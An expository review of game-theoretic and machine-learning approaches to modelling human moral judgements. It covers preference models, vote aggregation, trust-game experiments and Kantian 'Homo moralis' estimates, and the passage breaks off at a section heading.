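# Learning human moral judgements from data: game-theoretic and machine-learning methods

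## Moral judgements as data: the basic ideas and two ways to model them

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, an outcome or a rule is right or wrong, or better or worse than some alternative. Researchers in computer science, psychology and economics collect many such verdicts, write down a formal model that could have produced them, and test whether the model predicts people's verdicts on new cases. Whether the verdicts are correct is a separate question, which philosophers debate. A person's moral preference is the ranking of options that a model attributes to them to explain their judgements. The elicitation is the survey, game or interview used to collect the judgements.

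The motive for learning moral judgements from data is partly practical. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors do not match them swap donors, and computer programs already work out who receives which kidney. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computational ethics* that several matchings can help the same number of patients while helping different ones. Any way of choosing between those matchings amounts to a moral choice.

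Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether engineers must write ad hoc moral rules for each domain of this kind or whether a general method exists. Decision theory and game theory let artificial intelligence researchers improve one planning algorithm and then use it across domains, because the theory does not depend on the subject matter. Morality had no comparable theory. Maximizing the total of good consequences, the obvious candidate, conflicts with common judgement, since most people think it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs even if doing so would save five others. The paper proposes two ways to develop a better method, but it fits no model and reports no experiment, so it is best read as a research programme.

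### The two routes

One way to model moral judgements is to extend game theory, the mathematics of situations in which several parties with different interests affect one another. A game is often written as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player, each branch is an action open to that player, and each endpoint lists every player's payoff, or how well they have done. A solution concept is a rule for finding the actions that players will or should take in any such tree. The standard solution concepts assume that each player cares only about their own payoff. This assumption fails badly in experiments such as the trust game, where people hand back money they could keep. Conitzer and colleagues thought the natural fix, adding some concern for others to the payoffs, was insufficient because what one player owes another seems to depend on what the other has already done. They also conceded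 that a tree alone cannot represent some distinctions people care about, such as that between doing harm and allowing it.

The other approach starts from people's verdicts. Researchers describe many dilemmas as lists of features, ask people which action is right in each, and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Slides by Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues, which present the same proposal, illustrate it with a toy data set of eight cases. Each case is described by six features, present or absent, and labelled "yes" or "no". Criminal record and income are enough to sort all eight. Every case with a criminal record is labelled "no", and the labels of the rest depend on income. A learning algorithm finds such a pattern without anyone stating it beforehand, and a person can then read the pattern and object to it. Conitzer and colleagues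 wanted the pattern to be readable because they thought a moral agent should be able to explain why an act is right as well as choose it. Instead of a yes or a no, a regression can estimate how wrong an act is, and a Bayesian model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

Each approach can help improve the other. If a game-theoretic concept classifies an action as a betrayal, researchers can add that classification to the machine-learning data as a feature, and training then shows how much it helps predict people's verdicts. Conversely, if a classifier predicts verdicts well only after someone adds a feature that the game tree lacks, such as whether the agent acted or refrained from acting, the theorist knows what to add to the tree. In 2017, both approaches needed a human to translate a dilemma into abstract form, because programs could not yet work reliably from a plain-language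 story.

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) had already trained a neural network to learn moral verdicts from labelled cases. The cases involved killing or allowing to die, and differed in motive and consequence. He wanted to test the philosophical claim that people can reason from case to case without moral principles. The network could classify cases it had not seen, but Guarini found it much harder to account for reclassification, in which a reasoner revises an earlier verdict.

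Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, instead used labelled cases to extract a principle. In their dilemma, a patient refuses a treatment, and the health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored each action from −2 to +2 on how far it satisfied or violated three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. This gave 18 possible cases. From four of them, a program that learns logical rules derived the principle that the worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The principle matched the ethicists' consensus in the other 14 cases. The result is neat, but the domain is very small. The labels came from expert consensus, so the method was not tested on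 judges who disagree, and the researchers chose the three duties in advance.

Later work ranges between these positions. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place it on a continuum from hard-coded rules to fully learned behaviour. Training on labelled dilemmas is at the learned end, as is the now common practice of adjusting language models to human rankings of their outputs. They argue for combining rules with learning, because rules don't cover situations their writers failed to foresee, and learned systems reproduce flaws in their training signal.

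### Where features come from

A feature is a described property of a case that may matter morally. In a narrow domain, some features are easy to identify. For a driverless car about to crash, they include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For deciding who should receive a kidney, they include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Even in these domains, it is unclear where the list should end. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it should matter that one patient has made a large donation to medical research.

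A general method needs features that carry over from one domain to another, and the 2017 proposal draws on psychology and philosophy to find them. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, holds that moral intuitions fall under five headings: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty, authority, and purity. Later researchers added headings and split some of the originals. Test items based on the theory already exist. In one, which Sinnott-Armstrong and a different group of co-authors published in 2015, respondents read about a woman who throws a stapler at a colleague for snoring during her talk, and rate how wrong this is from one ("not at all") to five ("extremely"). In philosophy, Bernard Gert's *Common Morality* (2004) provides a list of morally relevant features that Conitzer and colleagues call very inclusive.

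Researchers can also ask the public. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a procedure that begins with an open survey on what should and should not influence who gets a kidney. The researchers then merge duplicates, fill gaps from philosophers' lists such as Gert's, and put the edited list to new respondents. The survey keeps the researchers from simply imposing their own theory, and the philosophers' lists add considerations that respondents answering quickly would accept but did not think of. Both sources show only that some people think a feature matters, not that it does.

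### From comparisons to scores

According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, people are better at naming the features that matter than at stating how much each should count. They therefore construct conflicts between features and infer the weights from people's answers. A pairwise comparison asks respondents to choose between two options, here which of two patients should get the one available kidney. Respondents don't have to use a numerical scale, on which one person's "very wrong" may be another's "somewhat wrong". The drawback is the number of questions. If each of three features can favour either patient, the features can conflict in three distinct ways. With ten features there are 511 ways, even before varying how large the differences are.

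To get from choices to weights, researchers need a model of how a person answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It dates from 1952 and remains the normal basis for learning from human preferences, according to *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024). Each option has a score, written $u$, and the probability that the respondent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

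$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. The further A's score exceeds the other, the closer the probability gets to one, following an S-shaped curve called the logistic function.

The simplest way to connect scores with features is a weighted sum. A hypothetical respondent gives 0.5 points for each dependent a patient has and 0.1 points for each year of life the transplant would add. Patient A has two dependents and would gain five years, while patient B has no dependents and would gain twenty.

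$$u(A) = 2 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.5 \qquad u(B) = 0 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 0.1 = 2.0$$

The difference is −0.5, so the respondent picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.38. The ratio of the weights gives an exchange rate, with one dependent counting as much as five years of life. With a third dependent, A would be as likely to be chosen as B. The absolute size of the weights reflects how consistently the respondent applies these values. Doubling both weights would leave the exchange rate unchanged but lower the probability of choosing A to about 0.27.

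The researcher sees only the choices and estimates the weights from them, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the respondent's answers most probable. If two patients differ only in that one has an extra dependent, and a respondent chooses that patient in 62 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting weight per dependent is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49.

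The weighted sum is a strong assumption. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose fitting models to such data, but they reject the idea that moral considerations simply add up like weights on a scale. They observe that many people count five child dependents in a patient's favour but would stop doing so if they learned that the patient had been convicted of child abuse. A model can account for this with an extra term that cancels the weight on dependents whenever the conviction is present, but someone has to suspect the interaction or supply enough data for an algorithm to find it.

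The 0.38 is also ambiguous. It could describe one person who would choose A on 38 occasions out of 100, or a hundred people, of whom 38 would always choose A and the other 62 never would. The formula fits both cases, and a researcher who pools everyone's answers without recording who gave which can't tell them apart.

### Combining judges who disagree

Conitzer and colleagues did not expect a moral AI system to give one true answer where people disagree. Its designers could adopt the values of a particular person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or fit a model to each person and take a vote among the models' outputs. The last two options are forms of aggregation, which combines several people's judgements or preferences into one ranking or decision. Some advocates of aggregation hope that it will also cancel out individual mistakes, but it has difficulties that voting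 researchers have long known about.

Suppose three judges each rank three patients, X, Y and Z, for a kidney. The first judge's order is X, Y, Z, the second's is Y, Z, X, and the third's is Z, X, Y. The first and third judges prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each judge is consistent. Whoever receives the kidney, two of the three judges would rather have given it to the same other patient. A single set of scores cannot reproduce this pattern, because scores always put the options in order. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the judges' pooled answers would give all three patients the same score and predict an even split on each pair, when the real split is two to one.

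The Borda count avoids circles by using whole rankings. It gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and adds the points over the voters. In the example above, every patient gets three points, so they tie. If instead three judges rank the patients X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, then X gets two points from each of the first three judges and none from the other two, for a total of six. Y gets one point from each of the three and two from each of the two, for a total of seven, and Z gets two. Y wins, even though a majority of three to two ranks X first. Two judges put X last, and the Borda count penalizes an option for that where a majority vote would not. Whether this is a virtue depends on how much one values a result that nobody ranks last.

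Anyone who pools comparisons and fits one Bradley–Terry model has already made this choice, usually without noticing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering. They define an option's Borda count as the average probability that a respondent prefers it to the alternatives, and they prove that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. In the five-judge example, the averages against the other two patients are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z, so the fitted model would put Y first. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and an unconstrained score for each option. A model that computes its scores from a few features doesn't meet the last assumption, so it may not reproduce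 the Borda order exactly.

This has two consequences for anyone who means to act on such a model. The first is that some respondents can gain by misreporting their answers once they know those answers will steer a decision, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with results from voting theory. In the example, if the three judges who favour X falsely rank Y last, X keeps its six points, Y drops to four, Z rises to five, and X wins.

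The other consequence is that the count reflects how often people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. If four customers in five gain one unit each from the omission and the fifth loses ten, the average customer is worse off by 1.2 units, yet customers prefer the omission by four to one. A model fitted to ratings of how good each option is would recover the average, if the ratings meant the same thing from person to person. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language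 Models* (2024) instead proposes stating the context explicitly, so that designers can openly choose the Borda count or some other rule.

### What a model is for

People can use the same data to predict what others will say, to learn what others would endorse on reflection, or to decide what is right. These aims call for different models, and much confusion in the field comes from failing to distinguish them.

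To test how well a model predicts moral judgements, researchers set some answers aside, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the hidden answers it gets right. A model built for prediction should include anything that influences people's answers, even influences they would be ashamed of. Some projects also aim to model how a person arrives at a choice. For that reason, one project supported by the John Templeton Foundation fits interpretable models to people's decisions in hundreds of annotated dilemmas. Capturing a person's reasoning is harder than predicting their answers, because two models can give the same answer in nearly every case but represent the reasoning quite differently.

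Predicting a person's moral judgements may not be enough to help them, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg illustrate with an example from a kidney surgeon. He was woken at three in the morning by a call saying that a donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, he had no time to read the charts, and presumably he liked some of his patients more than others. A model that predicted his choice perfectly would reproduce the effects of the grogginess and favouritism. To help him, a model would have to predict what he himself would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. Philosophers call a judge with those qualities an ideal observer. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe a similar device that would be dispassionate and consistent but would work from the user's own principles and values.

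Nobody can survey an ideal observer, so researchers have to extrapolate. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving different groups of respondents different amounts of information and measuring how much the answers shift. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They also suggest leaving out features like race that respondents agree should not count, though other details, such as a postal code, can reintroduce the same bias. As of 2021, they had not tested all of these plans.

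Even a perfect extrapolation would not settle what is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the judgement of an idealized person as fallible evidence about morality. Awad and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right, from normative ethics, the study of what is right. As an example of the two diverging in public policy, they cite a German commission on driverless cars that ruled out using the ages of potential victims to decide whom to save, while surveys found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues propose a computational form of reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which one adjusts general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. Survey data supply the verdicts, and formal rules supply the principles. When the two conflict, one must be revised,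 but statistics cannot determine which.

Framing effects show most clearly why the aims diverge. People give systematically different answers to the same dilemma when its wording or its position in a series changes. Conitzer and colleagues concluded that a system meant to mirror or predict human judgement has to replicate these effects, while one meant to judge coherently may have to avoid them.

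In the kidney example, suppose our respondent also favours whichever patient appears first on the page, which adds 0.7 points to that patient's score. With A shown first, A's score rises from 1.5 to 2.2 against B's 2.0, and the probability of choosing A is 0.55. With B shown first, it is 0.23. A predictor that left out the order would get both probabilities wrong and miss that the more likely choice changes between the two cases. But a hospital could hardly defend giving A the kidney because A's file lay on top. It would want the order term removed, which returns the probability to the original 0.38.

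Removing a term only gives a guess about what the person would say on reflection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer to predict how people would judge if they had seen both versions of the case, and someone who has seen both might settle on a view that neither version alone would have produced. It is also not always obvious what counts as a distortion. If a respondent gives a feature great weight when shown nine features but little when shown three, the longer list may have confused them, or it may have shown them a context in which the feature really does matter more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two explanations may be hard to tell apart by experiment.

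## Laboratory games: moral rules for players and moral motives inferred from play

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. In the version Conitzer and colleagues describe, player 1 receives $100 and may send any part of it to player 2. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and player 2 then decides how much to return. If she sends $50, he receives $150. If he returns $75, she ends with $125 and he ends with $75. Their total is $200, twice what it would have been if she had kept everything.

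Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which starts at the last decision and works back to the first. If player 2 cares only about his own money, he returns nothing, no matter how much he received. Player 1 foresees this and sends nothing.

People who play the game for real money generally give in both roles. A taste for gambling doesn't seem to explain the trust. According to *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020), many people who send money would refuse the same risk in an equivalent lottery. In experiments described in Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser also found that people treat a risk from another person differently from one from nature. Players are also unlikely to be giving because they can't work out the game, since it has only two steps. Conitzer and colleagues think that many people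 feel it is wrong for player 2 to return nothing after player 1 has trusted him, and that player 1 expects him to feel this way.

### Why altruism does not capture betrayal

To add altruism to the game, the theorist replaces each player's final payoff with a mixture of their own money and the other player's, then solves the game as before. Conitzer and colleagues give betrayal as an example of what this misses. Suppose someone knowingly gives you the choice between benefiting you both and taking even more for yourself while badly hurting them. Taking more seems wrong partly because they gave you that choice.

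Player 2 could end up with $150 and player 1 with $50 either because she sent him $50 of her own or because a coin toss divided the money. He can reach the same final divisions in both cases, so an altruist who looks only at final amounts would return the same sum. Yet keeping everything looks like betrayal if she trusted him with her money, and merely stingy if the coin toss gave it to him.

To repair this by adding a penalty for betrayal to the payoffs, a theorist must know which endpoints of the game tree deserve the penalty. Only one sequence of moves leads to each endpoint, but judging whether that sequence includes a betrayal requires knowing what player 1 could have had without trusting anyone. Finding that out is part of solving the game, so Conitzer and colleagues conclude that solving the game and deciding what the players owe each other have to happen together.

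### Solving the game, changing the preferences and solving it again

*An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008) proposes a procedure that solves a game for self-interested players, changes their preferences based on the solution, solves the game again, and repeats. In Conitzer and colleagues' summary, the change makes player 2 want player 1 to get at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless this would leave player 2 with less than he would have had there.

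They draw a small version of the trust game in which player 1 can send $0, $50 or $100 and player 2 can return only multiples of $100. Their summary is informal, but on a plain reading, where player 2 keeps as much as his new obligation allows, the procedure runs like this:

| Round | What player 2 tries to ensure | Returned out of $150 | Returned out of $300 | Player 1 sends | Player 1 and player 2 end with |
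|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only his own money | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 and $0 |
| 2 | She gets at least $100, if he keeps at least $0 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $150 and $50 |
| 3 | She gets at least $150, if he keeps at least $50 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $200 and $100 |

In round 1, player 1 keeps her $100, which becomes the standard for round 2. If she sends $50 and he returns nothing, she ends with $50, which is below the standard, so he returns the smallest sum he can, $100. Sending money now leaves her better off than keeping it. A fourth round doesn't change the outcome, which gives the players the largest total the game allows.

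But the result depends on the $100 steps. If player 2 could return any sum, in round 2 he would give back what player 1 sent. She would then end with $100 whatever she did, and would have no self-interested reason to send anything. The rule captures a duty not to leave someone worse off for having trusted you. It doesn't specify how the two should share the gain, so a player 2 who returns $75 for $50 must be following some further idea of fairness.

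### What a game tree leaves out

The 2008 procedure covers only two-player games with perfect information, where each player can see the whole state of the game, as in chess but not in poker. Conitzer and colleagues suggest extending it to more players and to hidden information. The game tree itself imposes another limit, which no new solution concept would remove.

They illustrate it with a runaway train that will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. The game tree has one decision with two branches, one ending in player 2's death and the other in player 3's. Nothing else distinguishes the branches, because the words a theorist writes beside them are not formally part of the game. Many people, including many philosophers, think it is wrong to divert the train, because diverting it does harm, whereas leaving it alone only allows harm. A program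 given only the tree could not reproduce their judgement.

Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at each decision point as "passive", such as leaving the train alone. This changes the mathematics only slightly, but whoever draws the game tree must then make part of the moral judgement before the program can start. The label is easy to choose for the train. It is harder to choose for a doctor who switches off a ventilator, which could be seen as killing the patient or as letting the disease take its course.

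What a player deserves raises a similar problem. A procedure like the 2008 one might already account for player 2 deserving less because of a move he made earlier in the game, but if he deserves less because of a crime he committed years before, the theorist has to add that fact to the game tree.

### Giving weight to what would happen if everyone did the same

The 2008 procedure starts with a moral idea and derives how people should play. Economists have also worked in the opposite direction, observing how people play and estimating which motives would explain it. One motive they have tested is a Kantian concern, the weight a player puts on what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull gave it a mathematical form in 2013 and called a player who has it *Homo moralis*. If $\pi(x,y)$ is a player's payoff from choosing $x$ when the other player chooses $y$,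 the player maximizes

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

The first term is the payoff the player expects. The second is the payoff they would get if the other player also chose $x$. When $\kappa$ is zero, the player is purely selfish, and when it is one, they choose the action that would be best if both players chose it.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against someone who will defect, cooperating is worth $(1-\kappa)\times 0 + \kappa\times 3 = 3\kappa$ and defecting is worth 1, so the player cooperates if $\kappa$ is above 1/3. Against someone who will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth $(1-\kappa)\times 5 + \kappa\times 1 = 5-4\kappa$, so the player cooperates only if $\kappa$ is above 1/2.

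A player with a $\kappa$ of 0.4 would thus cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the reverse of what most people think one should do. This happens because a player who cooperates loses 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, while the Kantian term is the same in both cases. The reversal can disappear if the players move one after the other. A player can then adopt the plan "cooperate first, return cooperation and punish defection". Two people who both follow this plan always cooperate, so the threat to punish does not lower their payoffs in the imagined world where everyone follows it.

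In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) distinguishes the Kantian concern from what economists call magical thinking. A player with the Kantian concern does not believe that their own choice makes the other player more likely to choose the same thing. Salonia also reports Alger and Weibull's theoretical result that natural selection favours *Homo moralis* when players don't know one another's preferences and similar players tend to meet. This result gives a reason to look for the motive, but only experiments can show whether people have it.

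### Separating a Kantian concern from generosity

Simple giving experiments cannot distinguish a Kantian concern from altruism, because both can lead to the same all-or-nothing choice. Suppose two risk-neutral people each have an equal chance of becoming the donor, who can give away any part of a sum of money, and the experimenter triples the gift. A player with a Kantian concern gives everything if its weight $\kappa$ is above 1/3 and nothing if it is below. An altruist gives everything if they value the other person's money more than a third as much as their own, and otherwise nothing.

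Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions*, therefore used games in which one player responds to another. The details that follow come from the July 2021 draft of the same title (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021). In one of its trust games, both players get 30 points if the first mover refuses to invest. If she invests, the second mover can either give back, and both get 70, or keep, and he gets 80 while she gets 20. A random draw decides who moves first, and each player plans what to do in both roles.

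A selfish player who expects the other to keep would refuse to invest. With the same expectation, a risk-neutral player with $\kappa$ above 0.2 and no concern for equality would invest, and would also give back as second mover, because everyone would get 70 if they all followed that plan. Her intention to give back affects her decision to invest, even though she will never play both roles in the same round. An altruist or someone who dislikes inequality considers only what they expect the other player to do.

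The prediction is different when the second mover can either keep 90 points and leave the first mover with 10, or give back so that each gets 50. Someone who plays each role half the time averages 50 points whether everyone gives back or everyone keeps, so the Kantian term gives a risk-neutral player no reason to give back. In the experiment, 62% of subjects invested and 51% gave back in the 70-point game, while 18% did each in the 50-point game. This drop fits a Kantian concern, but ordinary generosity would also produce one, because a second mover who gives back gives up 10 points in the 70-point game and 40 in the 50-point game.

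Subjects' expectations also make it harder to infer moral motives from their choices. On average, subjects in the 70-point game thought there was a 42% chance that the other player would give back. At those odds, investing earns an average of 41 points, compared with a certain 30 for not investing, so a selfish player who did not mind risk would invest too. An experimenter who did not ask subjects what they expected could easily mistake a self-interested investment for a moral one.

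### The experiment at Tilburg

In a laboratory at Tilburg University, 136 subjects each made decisions in six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six small trust games and six small ultimatum games. In the ultimatum games, the first mover proposes either an equal or an unequal split, and the second mover can reject an unequal one, which leaves both with little. Subjects chose for both roles, under neutral labels, and stated how likely they thought others were to make each choice. The experimenters paid them for their actions in one randomly chosen game and for the accuracy of their beliefs in another. Subjects also chose between lotteries, so that the analysis could separate caution about risk from concern for others.

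Across the prisoner's dilemmas, 30% of players cooperated when they moved first. When they moved second, 31% cooperated if the first mover had cooperated and 6% if the first mover had defected. In the ultimatum games, about half of players proposed the equal split, and 91% accepted the unequal split as responders.

Van Leeuwen and Alger explained these choices with a utility function that adds two parameters to *Homo moralis*:

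$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) - \alpha\,B(x,y) - \beta\,A(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here $B$ is how far the player expects to end up behind the other, and $A$ is how far they expect to end up ahead. Someone with positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$ dislikes inequality in either direction. Someone with positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$ dislikes being behind and enjoys being ahead, which the draft calls spite. If all three parameters are zero, the player is selfish. The probability of choosing a plan rises with its utility, following the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry model, extended to several options. Maximum likelihood estimation then yields a set of parameters and a noise level for each subject.

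For 27 subjects, the estimates came out implausibly large, probably because those subjects chose too erratically or followed some rule the function doesn't cover. Among the other 109, the median estimates were 0.14 for $\alpha$, −0.06 for $\beta$ and 0.18 for $\kappa$, with wide variation between people. The draft then grouped subjects into a few types, each with its own parameters:

| Model | Share of subjects | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) | κ (Kantian concern) |
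|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| | 38% | 0.27 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| Three types | 33% | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| | 30% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| | 37% | 0.27 | −0.31 | 0.18 |

One statistical criterion favoured two types and another favoured three. Every type had a $\kappa$ of about 0.2, so the Kantian term has a modest weight, about a quarter that of the player's own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a risk-neutral player with a $\kappa$ of 0.2 and no other concern would still defect, whatever they expected the other player to do.

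The published version also finds two or three types with a Kantian concern, but its abstract describes each as combining that concern with an aversion to being ahead, to being behind, or to both, and does not mention spite. In the draft, the estimate of spite already depended on how the model handled risk. Cautious people and people who dislike being ahead both tend to offer an equal split, so attributing more of this behaviour to caution lowers the estimate of $\beta$. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that nobody minded risk, the second type's $\beta$ rose from −0.31 to zero and its $\kappa$ fell to 0.11, although this version fitted the data less well. When they assumed instead that subjects predicted others' behaviour correctly, one of the three types had a $\kappa$ of 0.49. The estimates of $\kappa$ stayed positive throughout, but their size depends heavily on non-moral assumptions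 about risk and expectations.

### How much the Kantian term adds

To test their model's predictions, van Leeuwen and Alger left out one game at a time, estimated each subject's parameters from the other 17, and predicted the subject's whole plan for the missing game. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time.

| Model | Correct, one set of parameters per subject | Correct, two types |
|---|---|---|
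| Attitudes to inequality only | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| Inequality and negative reciprocity | 54.4% | 49.8% |
| Inequality and Kantian concern | 56.1% | 54.8% |

A model of pure self-interest was right 48.1% of the time. With individual estimates, adding the Kantian term ($\kappa$) to a model that already includes attitudes to inequality improves accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, or about one more correctly predicted game for every two subjects. The gain is larger when subjects are divided into two types. Provided the model includes $\kappa$, using two types predicts nearly as well as using a separate estimate for each person.

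The evidence for individuals is weaker than the type estimates suggest. Van Leeuwen and Alger compared versions of the utility function for each person, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Pure self-interest was the best description for 37 of the 109 subjects, and a version with $\kappa$ was best for 34. With only 18 games per person, a weak motive is hard to detect, so many of the apparently selfish subjects may have some Kantian concern. But the pooled result that every type has a Kantian concern doesn't show that almost every subject does.

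### Whether the motive is really moral

The group labelled spiteful in the draft has a positive $\kappa$, but its behaviour is far from what most people would call moral. Its members planned to defect at every point in 87% of the prisoner's dilemmas, and they neither invested nor gave back in 85% of the trust games. A positive $\kappa$ may help explain why they accepted 97% of the unequal offers in the ultimatum game. Someone who hates being behind has a reason to reject 15 points when the proposer would get 85. But someone who makes such offers does better, averaged over both roles, if everyone accepts them. The Kantian term rewards accepting for this reason, though it is odd to call this morality.

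The comparison with reciprocity also leaves an important rival untested, namely that the second mover gives back because the other player trusted him, which is the motive Conitzer and colleagues think is at work. The reciprocity model in the draft covers only *negative* reciprocity, which reduces concern for a player who has misbehaved. It has no effect in the trust games, because a first mover who invests has not misbehaved, and if she refuses, both players get the same amount and there is nothing to adjust. The Kantian term predicts better than a wish to punish bad behaviour, but whether it would do better than gratitude or a duty not to betray remains open. Van Leeuwen and Alger themselves name guilt and concern for one's image as motives still to compare.

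The same choice can also come from different motives. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, used the Tilburg data to study why people reject offers in the ultimatum game. They identified two types of people who both reject positive offers, so rejections alone would not have distinguished them. The two types behave differently in the dictator game, where one person decides how much to give.

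The design may also encourage the behaviour it measures. The Kantian question "What if we both did this?" has a clear meaning in these games because either player might end up in either role. But van Leeuwen and Alger cite an earlier experiment by Nagore Iriberri and Pedro Rey-Biel in which people unsure of their role chose less selfishly and did more to maximize the total payoff. People who always know their role, such as landlords and surgeons, may give the question less weight.

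### When is an action the same action?

Salonia's more basic objection is that the predictions depend on what the actions are called. In his example, two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose a player expects the other to choose middle or right with equal probability. Left would then earn nothing, while middle and right would each have an even chance of earning 1. Yet a player with $\kappa$ above 1/3 chooses left, because it is the only action that gives them 1 if both players choose it.

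Swapping the names "middle" and "right" for one of the players changes the prediction, even though the available outcomes stay the same. If both players choose "middle", each now gets 1, so the Kantian player can choose "middle" and have an even chance of winning.

Kantian equilibrium, a solution concept developed by the economist John Roemer, faces the same difficulty. In a standard equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their action alone, whereas in a Kantian equilibrium, no player would gain if everybody changed their action in an equivalent way. In one version, a fisher who considers working 10% longer asks what would happen to the catch if every fisher worked 10% longer. Roemer holds that such people have ordinary selfish preferences and differ only in how they optimize. Salonia argues that one can build this way of optimizing into the preferences and keep the model's properties.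 Choice data would then not show whether these people have an unusual moral preference or an unusual way of pursuing their own interest.

Salonia solves the labelling problem by defining changes as equivalent when they require equal sacrifices from the players who make them. A player considering a change asks what would happen if the others made equivalent changes. In symmetric games, this gives the same results as *Homo moralis* and Kantian equilibrium. It also works where players have different actions open to them, and renaming the actions makes no difference. However, the method requires comparing sacrifices between people, and choices alone do not reveal how those sacrifices compare.

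Finding the best common plan can also be very hard. Suppose two players each name one member of a large social network, and both win $1 if the two people they name are friends. The players must use the same plan, which may involve chance. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 implies that they do best by choosing at random from the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else. If that group has $k$ people, they win with probability $1 - 1/k$. Anyone who can compute the value of the best common plan can therefore work out the size of the largest such group, which no known algorithm can do quickly for every large network. The Tilburg games avoid the problem because a player never has more than eight plans to compare, apart from plans that involve chance. This difficulty would matter to anyone who wanted to use Kantian equilibrium as the general moral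 method that Conitzer and colleagues were looking for.

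## Models of hypothetical agreement: universalization and virtual bargaining

Psychologists have mostly explained moral judgements by rules and outcomes. On the dual-process account, associated with Joshua Greene, two processes compete. A fast, largely emotional one condemns acts that break a moral rule, such as killing one person to save five, while a slower, deliberate one adds up the consequences. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews evidence that people also ask what everyone affected could agree to. This idea comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on agreements between rational people.

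Some moral judgements are hard to explain without hypothetical agreement. Many people think it wrong not to vote, although one vote almost never changes a national result and many people who stay at home break no rule. People also excuse some acts that break a rule. Taking coffee from a colleague's desk is normally stealing, but it may be fine if the colleague would agree, knowing that they will want some of yours one day.

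Researchers have modelled two ways of thinking about agreement. Universalization means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Virtual bargaining means judging it by what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate.

### The fishing hook

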